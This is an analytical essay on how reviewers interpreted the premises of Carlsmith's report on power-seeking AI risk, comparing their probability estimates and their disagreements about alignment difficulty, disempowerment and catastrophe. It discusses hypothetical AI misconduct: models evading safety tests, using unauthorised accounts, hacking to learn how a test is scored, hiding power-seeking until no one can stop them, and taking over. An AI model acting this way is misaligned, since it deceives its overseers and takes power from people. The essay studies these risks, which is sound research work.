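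How useful planning is matters more than how "strong" is defined, because it also affects whether people could stop a misaligned system. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to be valuable enough to drive explosive growth, but he also expected specialised AI to help humans keep them in check, for instance by defending computers against hacking. Carlsmith replied in Aschenbrenner's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the abilities that make APS systems useful could also give them an advantage in science, strategy and persuasion. He would find it a "big source of comfort" if they did not, and he thought this would affect both Incentives and society's ability to correct its mistakes. Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives but gave Disempowerment half Carlsmith's probability, so their disagreement about what planning can achieve shows up in their estimates for Disempowerment.

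## "Much harder" and "superficially attractive"

Reviewers' estimates for the Alignment Difficulty premise range from 0.1% to 80%. The premise is true if a practically PS-aligned system is much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks worth deploying.

Reviewers had to decide for themselves how much harder counts as "much harder", whom the dangerous system has to attract, whether those people can know about the danger, and how bad the system's power-seeking has to be.

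### How much harder, and than what

Carlsmith gives no cut-off for "much". A company might be able to build a misaligned but superficially attractive system in ten years and an aligned one in eleven. The aligned system would take only 10% longer, so a reviewer thinking about total effort might not call it much harder to build. But if a rival were six months behind, the company would lose its lead by taking the extra year. Carlsmith worries about such races because time spent on alignment slows work on making systems more capable. A reviewer with a race in mind might call the aligned system much harder to build.

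The answer also depends on how hard it is to make a misaligned system look good. If testing improves until it catches most misaligned systems, the company might need ten years and eleven months to build a misaligned one that passes. The aligned system still takes eleven years, but it is now less than 1% harder to build. Better testing can therefore make the premise false even if alignment gets no easier. A reviewer who judged only how hard alignment is would tend to give too high an estimate.

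"By 2070" could mean at some point before 2070 or in 2070 itself. Kokotajlo, who thought APS systems were 50% likely by 2030, could have expected alignment to be very hard in the 2030s and routine by the 2060s without contradicting himself. Carlsmith seems to have meant the time when the systems become feasible, since he considers how hard alignment will be "by the time we can build APS systems at all".

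His abstract also differs from the survey in that it compares "aligned" systems with "misaligned" ones and leaves out the word "practically". He expected that building a system that wouldn't seek power on any physically possible input would be very difficult, but he was much less sure about one that only has to behave on the inputs it actually receives. Someone who remembered the abstract could therefore give a higher answer than someone who read the survey closely.

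Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version of the report edited to less than half its length for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Most of the reviews were already public by then, so we can't use the shorter text to learn how those reviewers had understood the premise.

### Attractive to whom

People don't usually keep using technology that obviously fails. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build reliable planes, people would stop flying, so we wouldn't expect constant crashes. Similarly, if designers can't give cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect the robots to sell poorly rather than kill many cats. He is more worried about misaligned systems that are good enough to offer, or seem to offer, profit, social benefits or a strategic advantage.

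Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes a deployed healthcare screening system with a flaw of this kind, though the system did not seek power. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. Black patients cost less because they had worse access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar argues that a flawed objective can cause large-scale harm only if the flaw is subtle enough that people deploy the system anyway.

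The premise doesn't specify who has to find deployment attractive. Suppose ten developers can each build a risky system, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding it attractive to deploy. Any one developer will probably turn it down, but the chance that at least one will want to deploy it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reviewer thinking about a responsible leading company could therefore give a much lower estimate than one thinking about everyone who might have the technology.

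Carlsmith was closer to the second view. When he explains his estimate for High-Impact Failures, he describes the systems as tempting "to some at least", and he expects developers to differ in how cautious they are and how much they care about other people. But he thinks regulation, legal liability and fear of public backlash will make many developers more careful.

### When people know about the danger

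"Superficially" suggests an attraction that disappears when someone looks closely. A reviewer might therefore count only systems with hidden dangers, but Carlsmith also meant systems that people know or suspect are dangerous. The survey wording allows for this, because "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this" implies that they might know.

A known risk can still be worth taking for a developer. If a company stands to gain $10 billion from a system that behaves and lose $40 billion from one that doesn't, it profits on average as long as the chance of misbehaviour is below 20%. The company could believe there is a 15% chance that the system will seek power and still expect to make $2.5 billion. Other people might lose a lot more than the company does.

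To illustrate the point, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and military strategies. Everyone knows that the chimps don't care about helping humans and would seize power in some circumstances. But when a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins using its own chimps, people will find it hard to keep theirs in the laboratory.

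Garfinkel wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he especially liked this analogy. He also said that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than anything else in Carlsmith's report. So his 15% probably doesn't come from thinking that a known danger makes a system unattractive.

### A model that its developer holds back

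Suppose a company plans to release a new model. Customers want it and it does well in ordinary tests, but in safety tests it sometimes uses accounts without permission, so the company cancels the release. Whether the model was "superficially attractive" to deploy depends on how we read that phrase.

| "Superficially attractive" means that | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model looks good until someone tests it carefully | Yes |
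| Its developer wants to release it after seeing the results | No, at least for now |
| Somebody who could release a similar model would do so despite the results | Perhaps, if a competitor is less careful |
| Its benefits are large enough to tempt people who know the risk | Yes |

The cancelled release counts against the premise only on the reading that requires the developer to want the model after the tests. It is also a small piece of evidence that testing works. Carlsmith thought the premise more likely false than true partly because he expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems were actively hiding them.

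If the company retrains the model until it passes, the retraining may have removed the problem or taught the model to recognise the tests. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying there. When he randomised the test inputs, they evolved to sometimes skip some of the tasks that sped up copying, so some faster organisms still passed. A model that learned something similar would be superficially attractive on all four readings.

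Reviewers could also disagree about whether the model counts as practically PS-misaligned. Using other people's accounts could count as power-seeking, since Carlsmith's examples include gaining unauthorised capabilities or channels of influence. But if the model simply misunderstood its permissions, the behaviour isn't misaligned in his sense, because the problem lies in its abilities, not its objectives. The model also might not be advanced enough to be an APS system.

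Deployment can be a matter of degree too. Carlsmith treats it as the point when a system leaves the laboratory and starts to influence the real world, but he notes that this may happen gradually. If the company's own engineers keep using the cancelled model to write software, some reviewers might say it is already partly deployed.

### Garfinkel's minimum seriousness

Next to his 15% estimate, Garfinkel wrote that he was unsure what counted as PS-misaligned. He thought some cases might be relatively mild or benign, so he supposed he was "assuming some minimum level of seriousness". This is the clearest direct evidence that a reviewer read part of Alignment Difficulty more narrowly than its wording requires.

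The survey's definition has no such minimum. A system that seeks power in a misaligned way even once, on an input it actually receives, isn't practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith knew that this covers some harmless cases, such as Garfinkel's example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. He chose not to narrow the definition further.

Garfinkel's minimum makes the premise harder to satisfy, because a system with only mild faults now counts as aligned, and such systems are easier to build. But it should hardly affect his total. Out of 200 futures with strong incentives to build APS systems, his 15% means that the premise is true in 30, and his 50% for High-Impact Failures means that 15 of those 30 include a high-impact failure.

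Now remove the minimum, and suppose this makes Alignment Difficulty true in another 50 futures, where only mild power-seeking is hard to avoid. His answers would change like this:

- **With the minimum:** 30/200 × 15/30 = 15% × 50% = 7.5%
- **Without it:** 80/200 × 15/80 = 40% × 19% = 7.5%

In this example, which uses an invented figure of 50 futures, the wording explains the whole gap between Garfinkel's 15% and Carlsmith's 40%. But Carlsmith's answers to the two premises multiply to 26%, about 3.5 times Garfinkel's 7.5%, and changing the minimum wouldn't remove that difference. If mild cases were the only reason for Garfinkel's lower answer on Alignment Difficulty, he should have given High-Impact Failures a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but he gave it 50% and Carlsmith gave it 65%.

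Anonymous 1 gave the same two premises 80% and 10%, which multiply to 8%, almost exactly Garfinkel's figure. We would expect this if Anonymous 1 had counted mild cases and Garfinkel hadn't, but the numbers alone don't show that. The short summary of Anonymous 1's objections gives another reason for the 10%, which is that early warnings and feedback would prevent high-impact failures.

### Systems that nobody wants to deploy

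Lifland objected that the premises leave out some catastrophes, such as those in which a system is deployed even though it isn't superficially attractive. Carlsmith had already conceded that this could happen through "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment, or gains influence outside it, before anyone decides to release it.

The premise misses more or fewer cases depending on whom the system has to attract. If one person wanting to deploy it is enough, the premise covers almost every deliberate deployment and leaves out only accidents. If the system has to attract a reasonably careful developer, the premise also leaves out reckless deployments.

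Lifland seems to have treated attractiveness as a real restriction, yet he gave Alignment Difficulty 75%. Even if unattractive systems accounted for the whole gap between his 30% estimate and his broader figure of 35–40%, including them would raise his estimate by at most a third, whereas Garfinkel's would have to rise 75-fold to reach 30%.

### Would a flawed system seek power?

Garfinkel's more important reason for his low answer was that he doubted systems with flawed objectives would generally try to gain power. Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that they would. In that version, if an APS system sometimes plans in pursuit of a problematic objective, we should expect it by default to seek power in misaligned ways on at least some possible inputs.

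In support, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of boxes and ramps and lock them in place. But the researchers weren't trying to discourage this, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had tried to.

Garfinkel accepted that seizing power would be the best strategy for the vast majority of possible objectives. But developers don't choose an objective at random, and he thought they could probably teach a system to give low ratings to harmful forms of power-seeking even if it had other faults. His example in *Alignment report reviewer questions* was the "non-violent door-user".

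Developers use human feedback to train a planning system not to hurt anyone and not to use fire exits. They penalise anything close to violence in many different situations, but the training environment has only one fire exit. The system learns to avoid violence in general and to avoid that particular door. In a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits but still doesn't hurt anybody, so its objectives are wrong but it isn't dangerous.

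Carlsmith found the example useful. He replied that the system's mistake was to give too little weight to a rule, and that a missing rule about fire exits doesn't obviously create a reason to seek power. An objective to achieve some outcome, such as learning as much science as possible, seems more likely to create one. He had deliberately written the report to cover both kinds of objective, and he agreed that the area needed more clarity.

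Garfinkel also described a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. If the car can then choose among five speeds at each of six steps, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off. If someone picked the car's favourite outcome at random, the car would almost certainly have to start the engine to reach it. But a trainer who penalises starting the engine can easily teach the car to leave it off. With 100 choices at each step there would be a trillion possible journeys, and the training would be no harder.

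The car doesn't plan, and it has only one action to avoid. Real systems would face many situations their trainers never saw. A system trained to stay away from doors marked "EXIT" in green might walk through one marked in red. Garfinkel thought this kind of mistake was very different from taking over the world. If trainers consistently penalise violence and coercion, the training would have to generalise extraordinarily badly to produce a competent conqueror. Trainers might also reward bad behaviour by mistake, but they would have to keep doing so as the system's attempts at conquest became increasingly obvious.

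Carlsmith worried less that trainers would reward obvious bad behaviour than that they would reward good behaviour with a bad motive behind it. A system trained to do science might first come to care about learning science at any cost. If it worked out that its developers would stop it from seizing resources, it could behave well until they could no longer stop it. Every reward for good behaviour would reinforce the hidden plan. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

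He also thought Garfinkel might be right that developers can train the dangerous behaviour away, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he saw two difficulties. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead if its trainers hadn't thought to penalise that. Developers also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want systems to learn new information and stay in working order.

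Both men also discussed the evidence from evolution. Humans often seek power, but Garfinkel pointed out that violence sometimes helped our ancestors to reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for killing someone. He recalled high-end estimates that people who passed on their genes may have committed, on average, about a quarter of a murder each. Even so, most people who realise they could get what they want by killing an acquaintance refuse to do it. He expected the refusal to be stronger in a system whose training had never rewarded violence.

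Garfinkel summed up the question by comparing planes with trousers. Crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail, so engineers have to work hard to prevent it. Trousers could explode if somebody filled the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions. He thought it was an open question whether making a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like making a plane that doesn't crash or trousers that don't explode. Carlsmith replied that many people worry because they consider power-seeking a natural way for strategic planners to fail, and that if they are wrong, "things are really looking up".

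Part of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Carlsmith is substantive, and rewording the premise wouldn't settle it. Garfinkel suggested asking directly how likely an APS system is to be PS-misaligned, instead of asking first whether it is misaligned and then whether the misalignment leads to power-seeking. Carlsmith agreed that this might be better. Even with the direct question, they could disagree about whether penalising violence in training works in situations the trainers never tried, which is a question about how AI systems behave.

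The evidence available in 2023 didn't settle it either. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, and some demonstrations in which they learned the wrong goal. In one, researchers always put the cheese in the upper right-hand corner of a maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese. As in the mistake with the fire exits, the agent was wrong about what to do but didn't try to gain power.

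When Hadshar wrote her review, she knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by a real-world AI system, though she considered the conceptual arguments strong. She interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI and no sceptics. Her review also predates the wide commercial use of AI agents, so the lack of examples at that time is weak evidence about more capable systems.

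### Thorstad's 0.1%

Thorstad gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1%. According to the summary of his objections in the public spreadsheet, he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Someone who doubts that power-seeking is a default should expect ordinary training to avoid it, and so should give the premise a lower probability. He has since argued in detail against the leading defences of instrumental convergence, so this doubt was probably sincere and important to him.

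The doubt in the summary doesn't explain why Thorstad's probability was so low. Garfinkel had a similar doubt, and explained it at length, but gave a probability 150 times higher. Thorstad might have been far more confident, set a very demanding standard for "much harder", or thought that no obviously useful system could turn out to be misaligned. The summary contains no comment on "much harder" or "superficially attractive". A different standard for "much harder" could explain the whole gap between his 0.1% and Carlsmith's 40% only if Thorstad, like Carlsmith, thought there was about a 40% chance that aligned systems would be considerably harder to build.

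In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad treats Carlsmith's premises as separate claims instead of conditioning each on the ones before it. If he had done something similar in the survey, and meant 0.1% as the chance that the first three premises are all true, his conditional answer would have been 0.1% ÷ (75% × 20%), or about 0.7%. Nothing in the spreadsheet suggests that he did, and 0.7% is still about 60 times lower than Carlsmith's answer.

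### What the other reviewers wrote

The spreadsheet's summaries for five more reviewers include something relevant to Alignment Difficulty, but none of these summaries includes how much harder "much harder" has to be.

| Reviewer | Answer | Relevant comment |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | Better control over AI decisions may be necessary for making AI more capable |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | Alignment is likely to be difficult |
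| Nanda | 70% | The discussion of deployment should say more about people's biases |
| Levinstein | 65% | Humans aren't especially power-seeking |
| Wallace | 30% | Understanding AI goals is probably closely connected with being able to build APS systems at all |

On any reading, Wallace's comment is a reason to expect alignment to be easier. If people can't build APS systems without understanding their goals, they will have the knowledge they need for alignment by the time they build the systems. He also doubted that developers would teach AI goals through anything as crude as training data. Carlsmith raised the same possibility but pointed out that developers can often train a system to do something long before they understand how it does it. They can also train bigger models and sell them without that understanding.

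Anonymous 1 thought along similar lines to Wallace but gave 80%. Wallace suspected the connection was real, while Anonymous 1 only thought it possible, which could explain much of the difference. Levinstein shared part of Garfinkel's doubt about power-seeking but still gave 65%. He may have given that doubt less weight than Garfinkel did, or counted milder cases.

Nanda's comment bears on what "attractive" means. A company that weighs costs and benefits carefully might reject a system that an overexcited one would release. If Nanda counted such systems as attractive, more systems would qualify, which would support a high answer like his 70%. He could also have read the wording as Carlsmith did but expected people to make worse decisions.

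Aschenbrenner gave 40%, the same as Carlsmith, and Tarsney gave 50%, but the summaries contain nothing about how either of them read the premise. Soares gave 95%, but his version assumed only that APS systems would be feasible, not that there would also be strong incentives to build them.

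## "High-impact", "disempowerment" and "existential catastrophe"

Garfinkel would have preferred to skip High-Impact Failures, partly because he didn't know what an APS system causing a trillion dollars of damage would look like. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he listed as possibilities a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, the destruction of buildings and goods, a policy that slows economic growth, the collapse of a valuable company, and political unrest. Some would be much more frightening than others to someone worried about permanently losing control of AI.

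The kind of failure a reviewer pictures also affects the next answer. Ten thousand frauds of $100 million each add up to a trillion dollars, which the premise allows because it refers to damage that systems cause "collectively". Fairly weak systems might commit these frauds, and the authorities might deal with them one at a time. A system that seized a country's power stations could do just as much damage, but it would be a much worse sign for humanity. A reviewer who thought of the frauds should therefore give High-Impact Failures a higher probability, and Disempowerment a lower one, than a reviewer who thought only of the power stations.

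In the report's wording, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes, damage counts only if it comes from systems that seek power in "unintended" ways "because of problems with their objectives". The survey instead uses the single word "misaligned", which a footnote defines to mean much the same. A reviewer who had forgotten the footnote might have counted a crash caused by trading programs misjudging the market.

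AI systems might also gain power without doing any damage. Carlsmith replied to Garfinkel that they could "outgrow" human institutions, for instance by running a very successful economy and expanding into space much faster than humans did. Since the trillion dollars is only an example, a reviewer could still call this high-impact. But if a reviewer requires damage, High-Impact Failures is no longer an entailed premise, because AI systems could end up with nearly all the power without making it true. That reading would lower the reviewer's total estimate as well as their answer for this premise.

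The choice of standard also matters for smaller incidents. Suppose several hundred AI agents being tested by a laboratory break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. Even if the company was worth $13 billion and the attack destroyed it, the loss would be only 1.3% of a trillion dollars.

Someone who considers any serious break-in at another company high-impact could include this one. But the premise also requires deployed APS systems, and these agents are still being tested and might not be APS systems. The attack is closer to what Carlsmith calls a warning shot, an early case of misaligned power-seeking that people can still correct, such as breaking out of a contained environment.

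### Whether the answers offset each other

If reviewers differed only in how they read "high-impact", those who gave lower estimates for High-Impact Failures would give higher ones for Disempowerment, and the product of the two would be the same for every reviewer. Ten reviewers gave a separate estimate for each premise.

| Reviewer | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Both, given the earlier premises |
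|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Anonymous 1 gave the lowest answer on High-Impact Failures and the second highest on Disempowerment, as we would expect from a very strict reading of "high-impact". Levinstein and Nanda also fit the pattern. Levinstein was 17 points higher than Nanda on High-Impact Failures and 14 points lower on Disempowerment, and both ended up at 40%. But ten reviewers make 45 pairs, so a match like this could easily be a coincidence.

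Most reviewers who gave a high estimate for one premise also gave a high estimate for the other. The rank correlation between the two premises is 1 if the reviewers fall in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is about 0.4 for all ten reviewers and about 0.8 without Anonymous 1. If the reviewers' estimates had differed mainly because they read "high-impact" differently, the correlation should have been negative.

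This doesn't prove that they all read "high-impact" in the same way. People who are pessimistic about AI tend to give both premises higher probabilities, which could hide a smaller effect of the wording. But the wording can't have been the main influence on these answers unless a stronger influence had the opposite effect.

Even Anonymous 1's answers could come from the reviewer's confidence in early warnings and feedback. If a system causes a trillion dollars of damage anyway, those safeguards have already failed, so it makes sense to be pessimistic about what happens next. Soares had a related reason for expecting few failures that are both enormous and correctable. According to the summary in the public spreadsheet, he thought only systems within a narrow band of capability would cause them. Both arguments are about how AI will behave and how people will respond, and they apply under any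 fixed standard for "high-impact".

### What counts as disempowerment

Garfinkel thought "permanent disempowerment of ~all of humanity" was the phrase in the report that most needed clarifying, because it described the main outcome being predicted. He was sure it covered AI systems killing everyone and an AI government that imprisons or persecutes people and takes no input from them. Carlsmith confirmed that these were close to what he usually imagined. He added futures in which humans face no persecution but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their goals, especially on the cosmic scale he thinks would otherwise have been possible.

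To test the phrase, Garfinkel asked about *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a world full of emulated human minds, or "ems", that run on computers. Garfinkel suggested imagining that developers had made the ems through very good imitation learning, which trains a system to copy what people do. He could see a case both for and against saying that humanity had lost power in this world.

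Carlsmith replied that, if the ems had nearly all the power, whether humanity had been disempowered would depend partly on whether the ems were human. He tends to count literal emulations of people as human for this purpose, so humanity would still be in charge. If the ems weren't human, he would want to know how intentional the transfer of power had been. Humans might have given up power through a long series of voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, even though most wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought about it. He called this "kind of an edge case" and said it could matter in practice.

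In his objections, Levinstein asked for more attention to humans handing over power voluntarily. Later authors have made a similar process their main concern. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* summarises *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose control of the economy, the state and culture as more competitive machines take over their roles. If none of those machines seeks power in misaligned ways, this future doesn't satisfy the survey's premise, but a reviewer who considered only the outcome would probably count it anyway.

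A similar problem comes up when a few people keep power. Bales mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one group of humans might use AI systems to seize power from everyone else. Almost all of humanity would then be powerless, but the AI systems might have done exactly what their users wanted. Bales treats the meaning of "human disempowerment" as something to settle before assessing how likely a takeover is.

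Carlsmith and Garfinkel also discussed how much people would have to lose to count as disempowered. Garfinkel described a benign dictator, an AI system that acts as if it cares about human welfare and inequality but resists attempts to shut it down. He wasn't sure this would be disempowerment if the median person had about as much individual freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wouldn't be, provided humans could still direct "tons of resources" as they wished. Elsewhere in the same document, he described the bad outcome as one in which humans have very little influence over the future, weighted by resources, compared with what would have been possible.

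Suppose humans keep the Earth and live more comfortably than they do now, while AI systems take over the rest of the reachable universe. A reviewer who judges by people's daily lives would say humanity hasn't lost its power, while one who compares human influence with what it could have been would probably say it has. If both gave this outcome a 10% probability at the Disempowerment stage, their different readings of the word alone could put their answers 10 percentage points apart. Their overall estimates would also differ if the reviewer who counted the outcome as disempowerment considered it a catastrophe too.

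Reviewers could also disagree about "permanently". Carlsmith's report describes people sharing power with misaligned systems that they can't defeat or can't fight without unacceptable losses. He distinguishes this from losing power entirely but doubts that it would last, because the systems could have reasons to keep gaining power. A reviewer would count this as permanent disempowerment only if they expected the arrangement to collapse.

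Garfinkel also asked whether humans might lose power gradually, with different AI systems removing another "unit" of human agency each year. Carlsmith thought this was possible but was more hopeful that people would notice and stop a gradual loss. He put most weight on scenarios in which a subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage, or in which misaligned systems around the world gain power over a period of perhaps less than five years, without any single disaster or coordinated rebellion. He said he would like to be clearer about this himself, so the reviewers can't have had a precise picture of it.

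### One system or many

In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner argued that a dangerous APS system would appear in a world full of other advanced AI, and that its rivals would keep it in check. He compared it to China, which he considered badly misaligned and which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also mentioned Amazon, which is powerful but which society more or less manages to direct towards its own goals. He thought competition and correction were generally very good at restraining agents like these.

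He considered the objection that an APS system would be much cleverer than any country or company, but thought people who raise it tend to assume that one system suddenly leaps ahead of everyone else. He agreed that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could build an advanced APS system in a world like today's, but he expected AI to develop in a world with many powerful competitors.

Carlsmith replied that his report didn't depend on one system taking over the world. He was mainly worried that misaligned systems in general would become more capable than humans and the tools humans control. Humans would then lose power even if the systems kept competing with each other. Similarly, chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans, even though no single person rules the world and people often restrain each other.

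He gave the example of several powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none can defeat the others, but humans and the institutions that serve them can't compete with any of the systems. The rivalry prevents any one system from ruling the world, but it doesn't give humans back any of their power.

Aschenbrenner imagined people gradually giving control to many different AIs, but he thought a takeover would require the AIs to fail in similar ways and deceive humans together from the beginning. Carlsmith thought widespread misalignment was plausible without any such conspiracy. So Aschenbrenner may have given Disempowerment a low probability partly because he pictured either one dominant system or a coordinated group. The document contains no revised estimate, so we don't know whether Carlsmith's explanation would have raised Aschenbrenner's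 20%.

### What remained after the correction

Once both men were considering competition between humans and many AI systems, the question was whether humans could keep up. Humans might build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which Carlsmith thought would be great but might be too difficult. Otherwise they would have to rely on advantages such as specialised AI, computer security and existing armies. Carlsmith thought these would mostly be a temporary fix, if they worked at all, and suspected that this was the main source of disagreement.

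The table gives some of Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism and Carlsmith's replies.

| Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| People can easily tell one AI system to fight another | Misaligned systems are hard to direct, and people who want one to win will be tempted to give it more power |
| Many different systems are unlikely to fail in the same way | They could all be misaligned if nobody has learned how to align any of them |
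| A navy can stop shipments of chips, and missiles can destroy data centres | A trained system may not need much of the world's computing power, and it could hide or defend what it uses |
| A frightening failure could lead to a moratorium while people solve alignment | Few systems would be dangerous enough to cause a worldwide moratorium but too weak to take over |
| Societies are already too cautious, as when they suspended a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects | This helps, but there are counterexamples, such as gain-of-function research |

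Reviewers could define "disempowerment" the same way and still disagree about all of this. Carlsmith also didn't assume that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a world takeover. For example, a system might copy itself onto the internet, quietly earn money and become one of the many problems the world lives with. He expected humans and AI systems to bargain in complicated ways if progress was slow and power was spread out, and he found that somewhat comforting.

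They also disagreed about what kind of AI would take over. Aschenbrenner thought people would fight hard against a system with terrible objectives, as they had fought the Nazis, and would probably win. He therefore expected the systems they let take over to be only subtly misaligned. One might maximise GDP without cheating on the statistics, but give too little weight to opera. He compared the most likely result to a political party you dislike coming to power, and wrote that this objection was "probably mostly a problem I have with the framing" of disempowerment.

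Because of the framing, he mostly counted catastrophic takeovers under Disempowerment and left out the mild ones. He said he would have given Catastrophe a lower probability if he had included them. This is direct evidence that a reviewer moved probability between two premises because of how he read one of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 futures with high-impact failures, 20 end in a takeover he would count and another 20 end in a mild one he would not. His 50% for Catastrophe applies only to the first 20, so 10 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe.

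- **Leaving out mild takeovers:** 20/100 × 10/20 = 20% × 50% = 10%
- **Including them:** 40/100 × 10/40 = 40% × 25% = 10%

With these invented numbers, Aschenbrenner would agree with Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, but his answer on Catastrophe would fall from 50% to 25%, further below Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith's answers to the two premises multiply to 38%, almost four times Aschenbrenner's 10%, and including the mild takeovers would not change that ratio.

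Aschenbrenner may also have counted some of his doubt twice. If his 20% covered only takeovers that would be existential catastrophes, he should have given Catastrophe close to 100% instead of 50%. That would roughly double his total from about 0.5% to 1%, still only a fifth of Carlsmith's. But he wrote that he was "mostly" leaving out mild cases, and he had a separate reason for the 50%, that AI systems might have better values than humans.

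He argued that evolution is a simple, unintelligent process that still gave humans a sophisticated morality, so AI training might do the same. He also suggested that a cleverer system might be more likely to know what is right. Carlsmith didn't expect intelligent systems to converge on the right values, and thought a system trained to maximise clicks on a website wouldn't develop something like human morality. He expected most takeovers to involve systems that aren't evil but whose values are unrelated to what people care about.

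Carlsmith also rejected the idea that people would mostly lose power because they didn't mind losing it. He thought that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people would want to stop what was happening but be unable to. He also distrusted a GDP-maximising system, because pursuing GDP to an extreme could break its current link to human welfare.

### When losing power is a catastrophe

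Aschenbrenner was also pessimistic about what humans would do if they stayed in charge. He thought an AI that maximised GDP might do better than present human society, which could end up "sedentary and decadent and stuck on this planet". This matters because existential catastrophe involves a comparison. Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, took it to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have.

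Ord deliberately left open how to measure that value. Suppose the best future humans could reach is worth 100 points, the average future they would reach without an AI takeover is worth 30, and a takeover leads to one worth 20. The takeover then loses 80% of the best future's value, but only a third of the average. Two reviewers could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

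Carlsmith saw problems with both approaches. After a takeover, an excellent future might still be "open" because the AI systems could choose it, even if they almost certainly wouldn't. If people compare average values instead, merely learning that the universe is smaller than they thought could count as an existential catastrophe. He didn't try to settle the definition.

Tarsney gave Catastrophe a probability of 80%. According to the summary in the public spreadsheet, he found it plausible that, in futures where humans lose power, they should have given it to the AI systems but didn't. That view can lower the probability without changing what "catastrophe" means. Carlsmith's report allows that some AI systems might matter morally and that humans might eventually be right to give them power, but it concerns cases where humans lose power unintentionally.

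Garfinkel, who gave Catastrophe 75%, made a similar argument. Humans might enslave AI systems, allow far fewer of them to exist than they should, or create systems that suffer. If people are very unwilling to give up power, they might lose it only by accident, and the accident could be morally desirable. He also suggested that competition might produce AI systems with much the same traits whether or not people solve alignment, in which case losing control would make less difference to the distant future.

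These arguments had only a small effect on the totals. With Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe, Tarsney's total would rise from 3.5% to 4.2% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 0.5%.

The spreadsheet has no figure for Wallace on Catastrophe, but his other five answers multiply to 1.7%, and his stated overall estimate is 2%. If he got that estimate by multiplying all six probabilities and rounding to the nearest whole percentage, he must have put Catastrophe at about 88% or higher. He may have thought the answer too obvious to give, but the spreadsheet doesn't include a reason for the omission.

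Anonymous 2's answer, far below 0.1%, is much harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. Someone could believe this if they expected AI systems to create an excellent future, or if they counted only human extinction as a catastrophe and thought the systems would almost certainly leave people alive. The spreadsheet's summary of Anonymous 2's objections mentions neither view.

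This reviewer may instead have estimated the chance that the whole chain of events would happen, without assuming that humans had already lost power. The reviewer had put Disempowerment far below 1%, and so would naturally give the whole chain an even lower figure. The spreadsheet marks the answer as a possible misinterpretation but gives no details. If the reviewer did misread the question this way, multiplying the answer by the other five counts the earlier doubts twice.

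We can't replace the figure with 95% and treat the result as Anonymous 2's real view, because the reviewer also gave an overall estimate below 0.001%. Even with Catastrophe at 100%, the product would stay below 0.5%, so Anonymous 2 would still be among the most optimistic reviewers.

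## Repeating the questions, and studies that separate wording from belief

Between August and October 2022, 21 superforecasters (forecasters with a strong record of accuracy) answered almost the same survey as the 2021 reviewers. Good Judgment organised the survey under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other and change their answers, and reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

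The table compares the medians from that final round with those of the 2021 reviewers. The reviewers' medians for the premises leave out Soares and Anonymous 2, who didn't give comparable answers, but the overall figure includes them.

| Premise | 2021 reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 57.5% | 58% |
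| High-Impact Failures | 64% | 25% |
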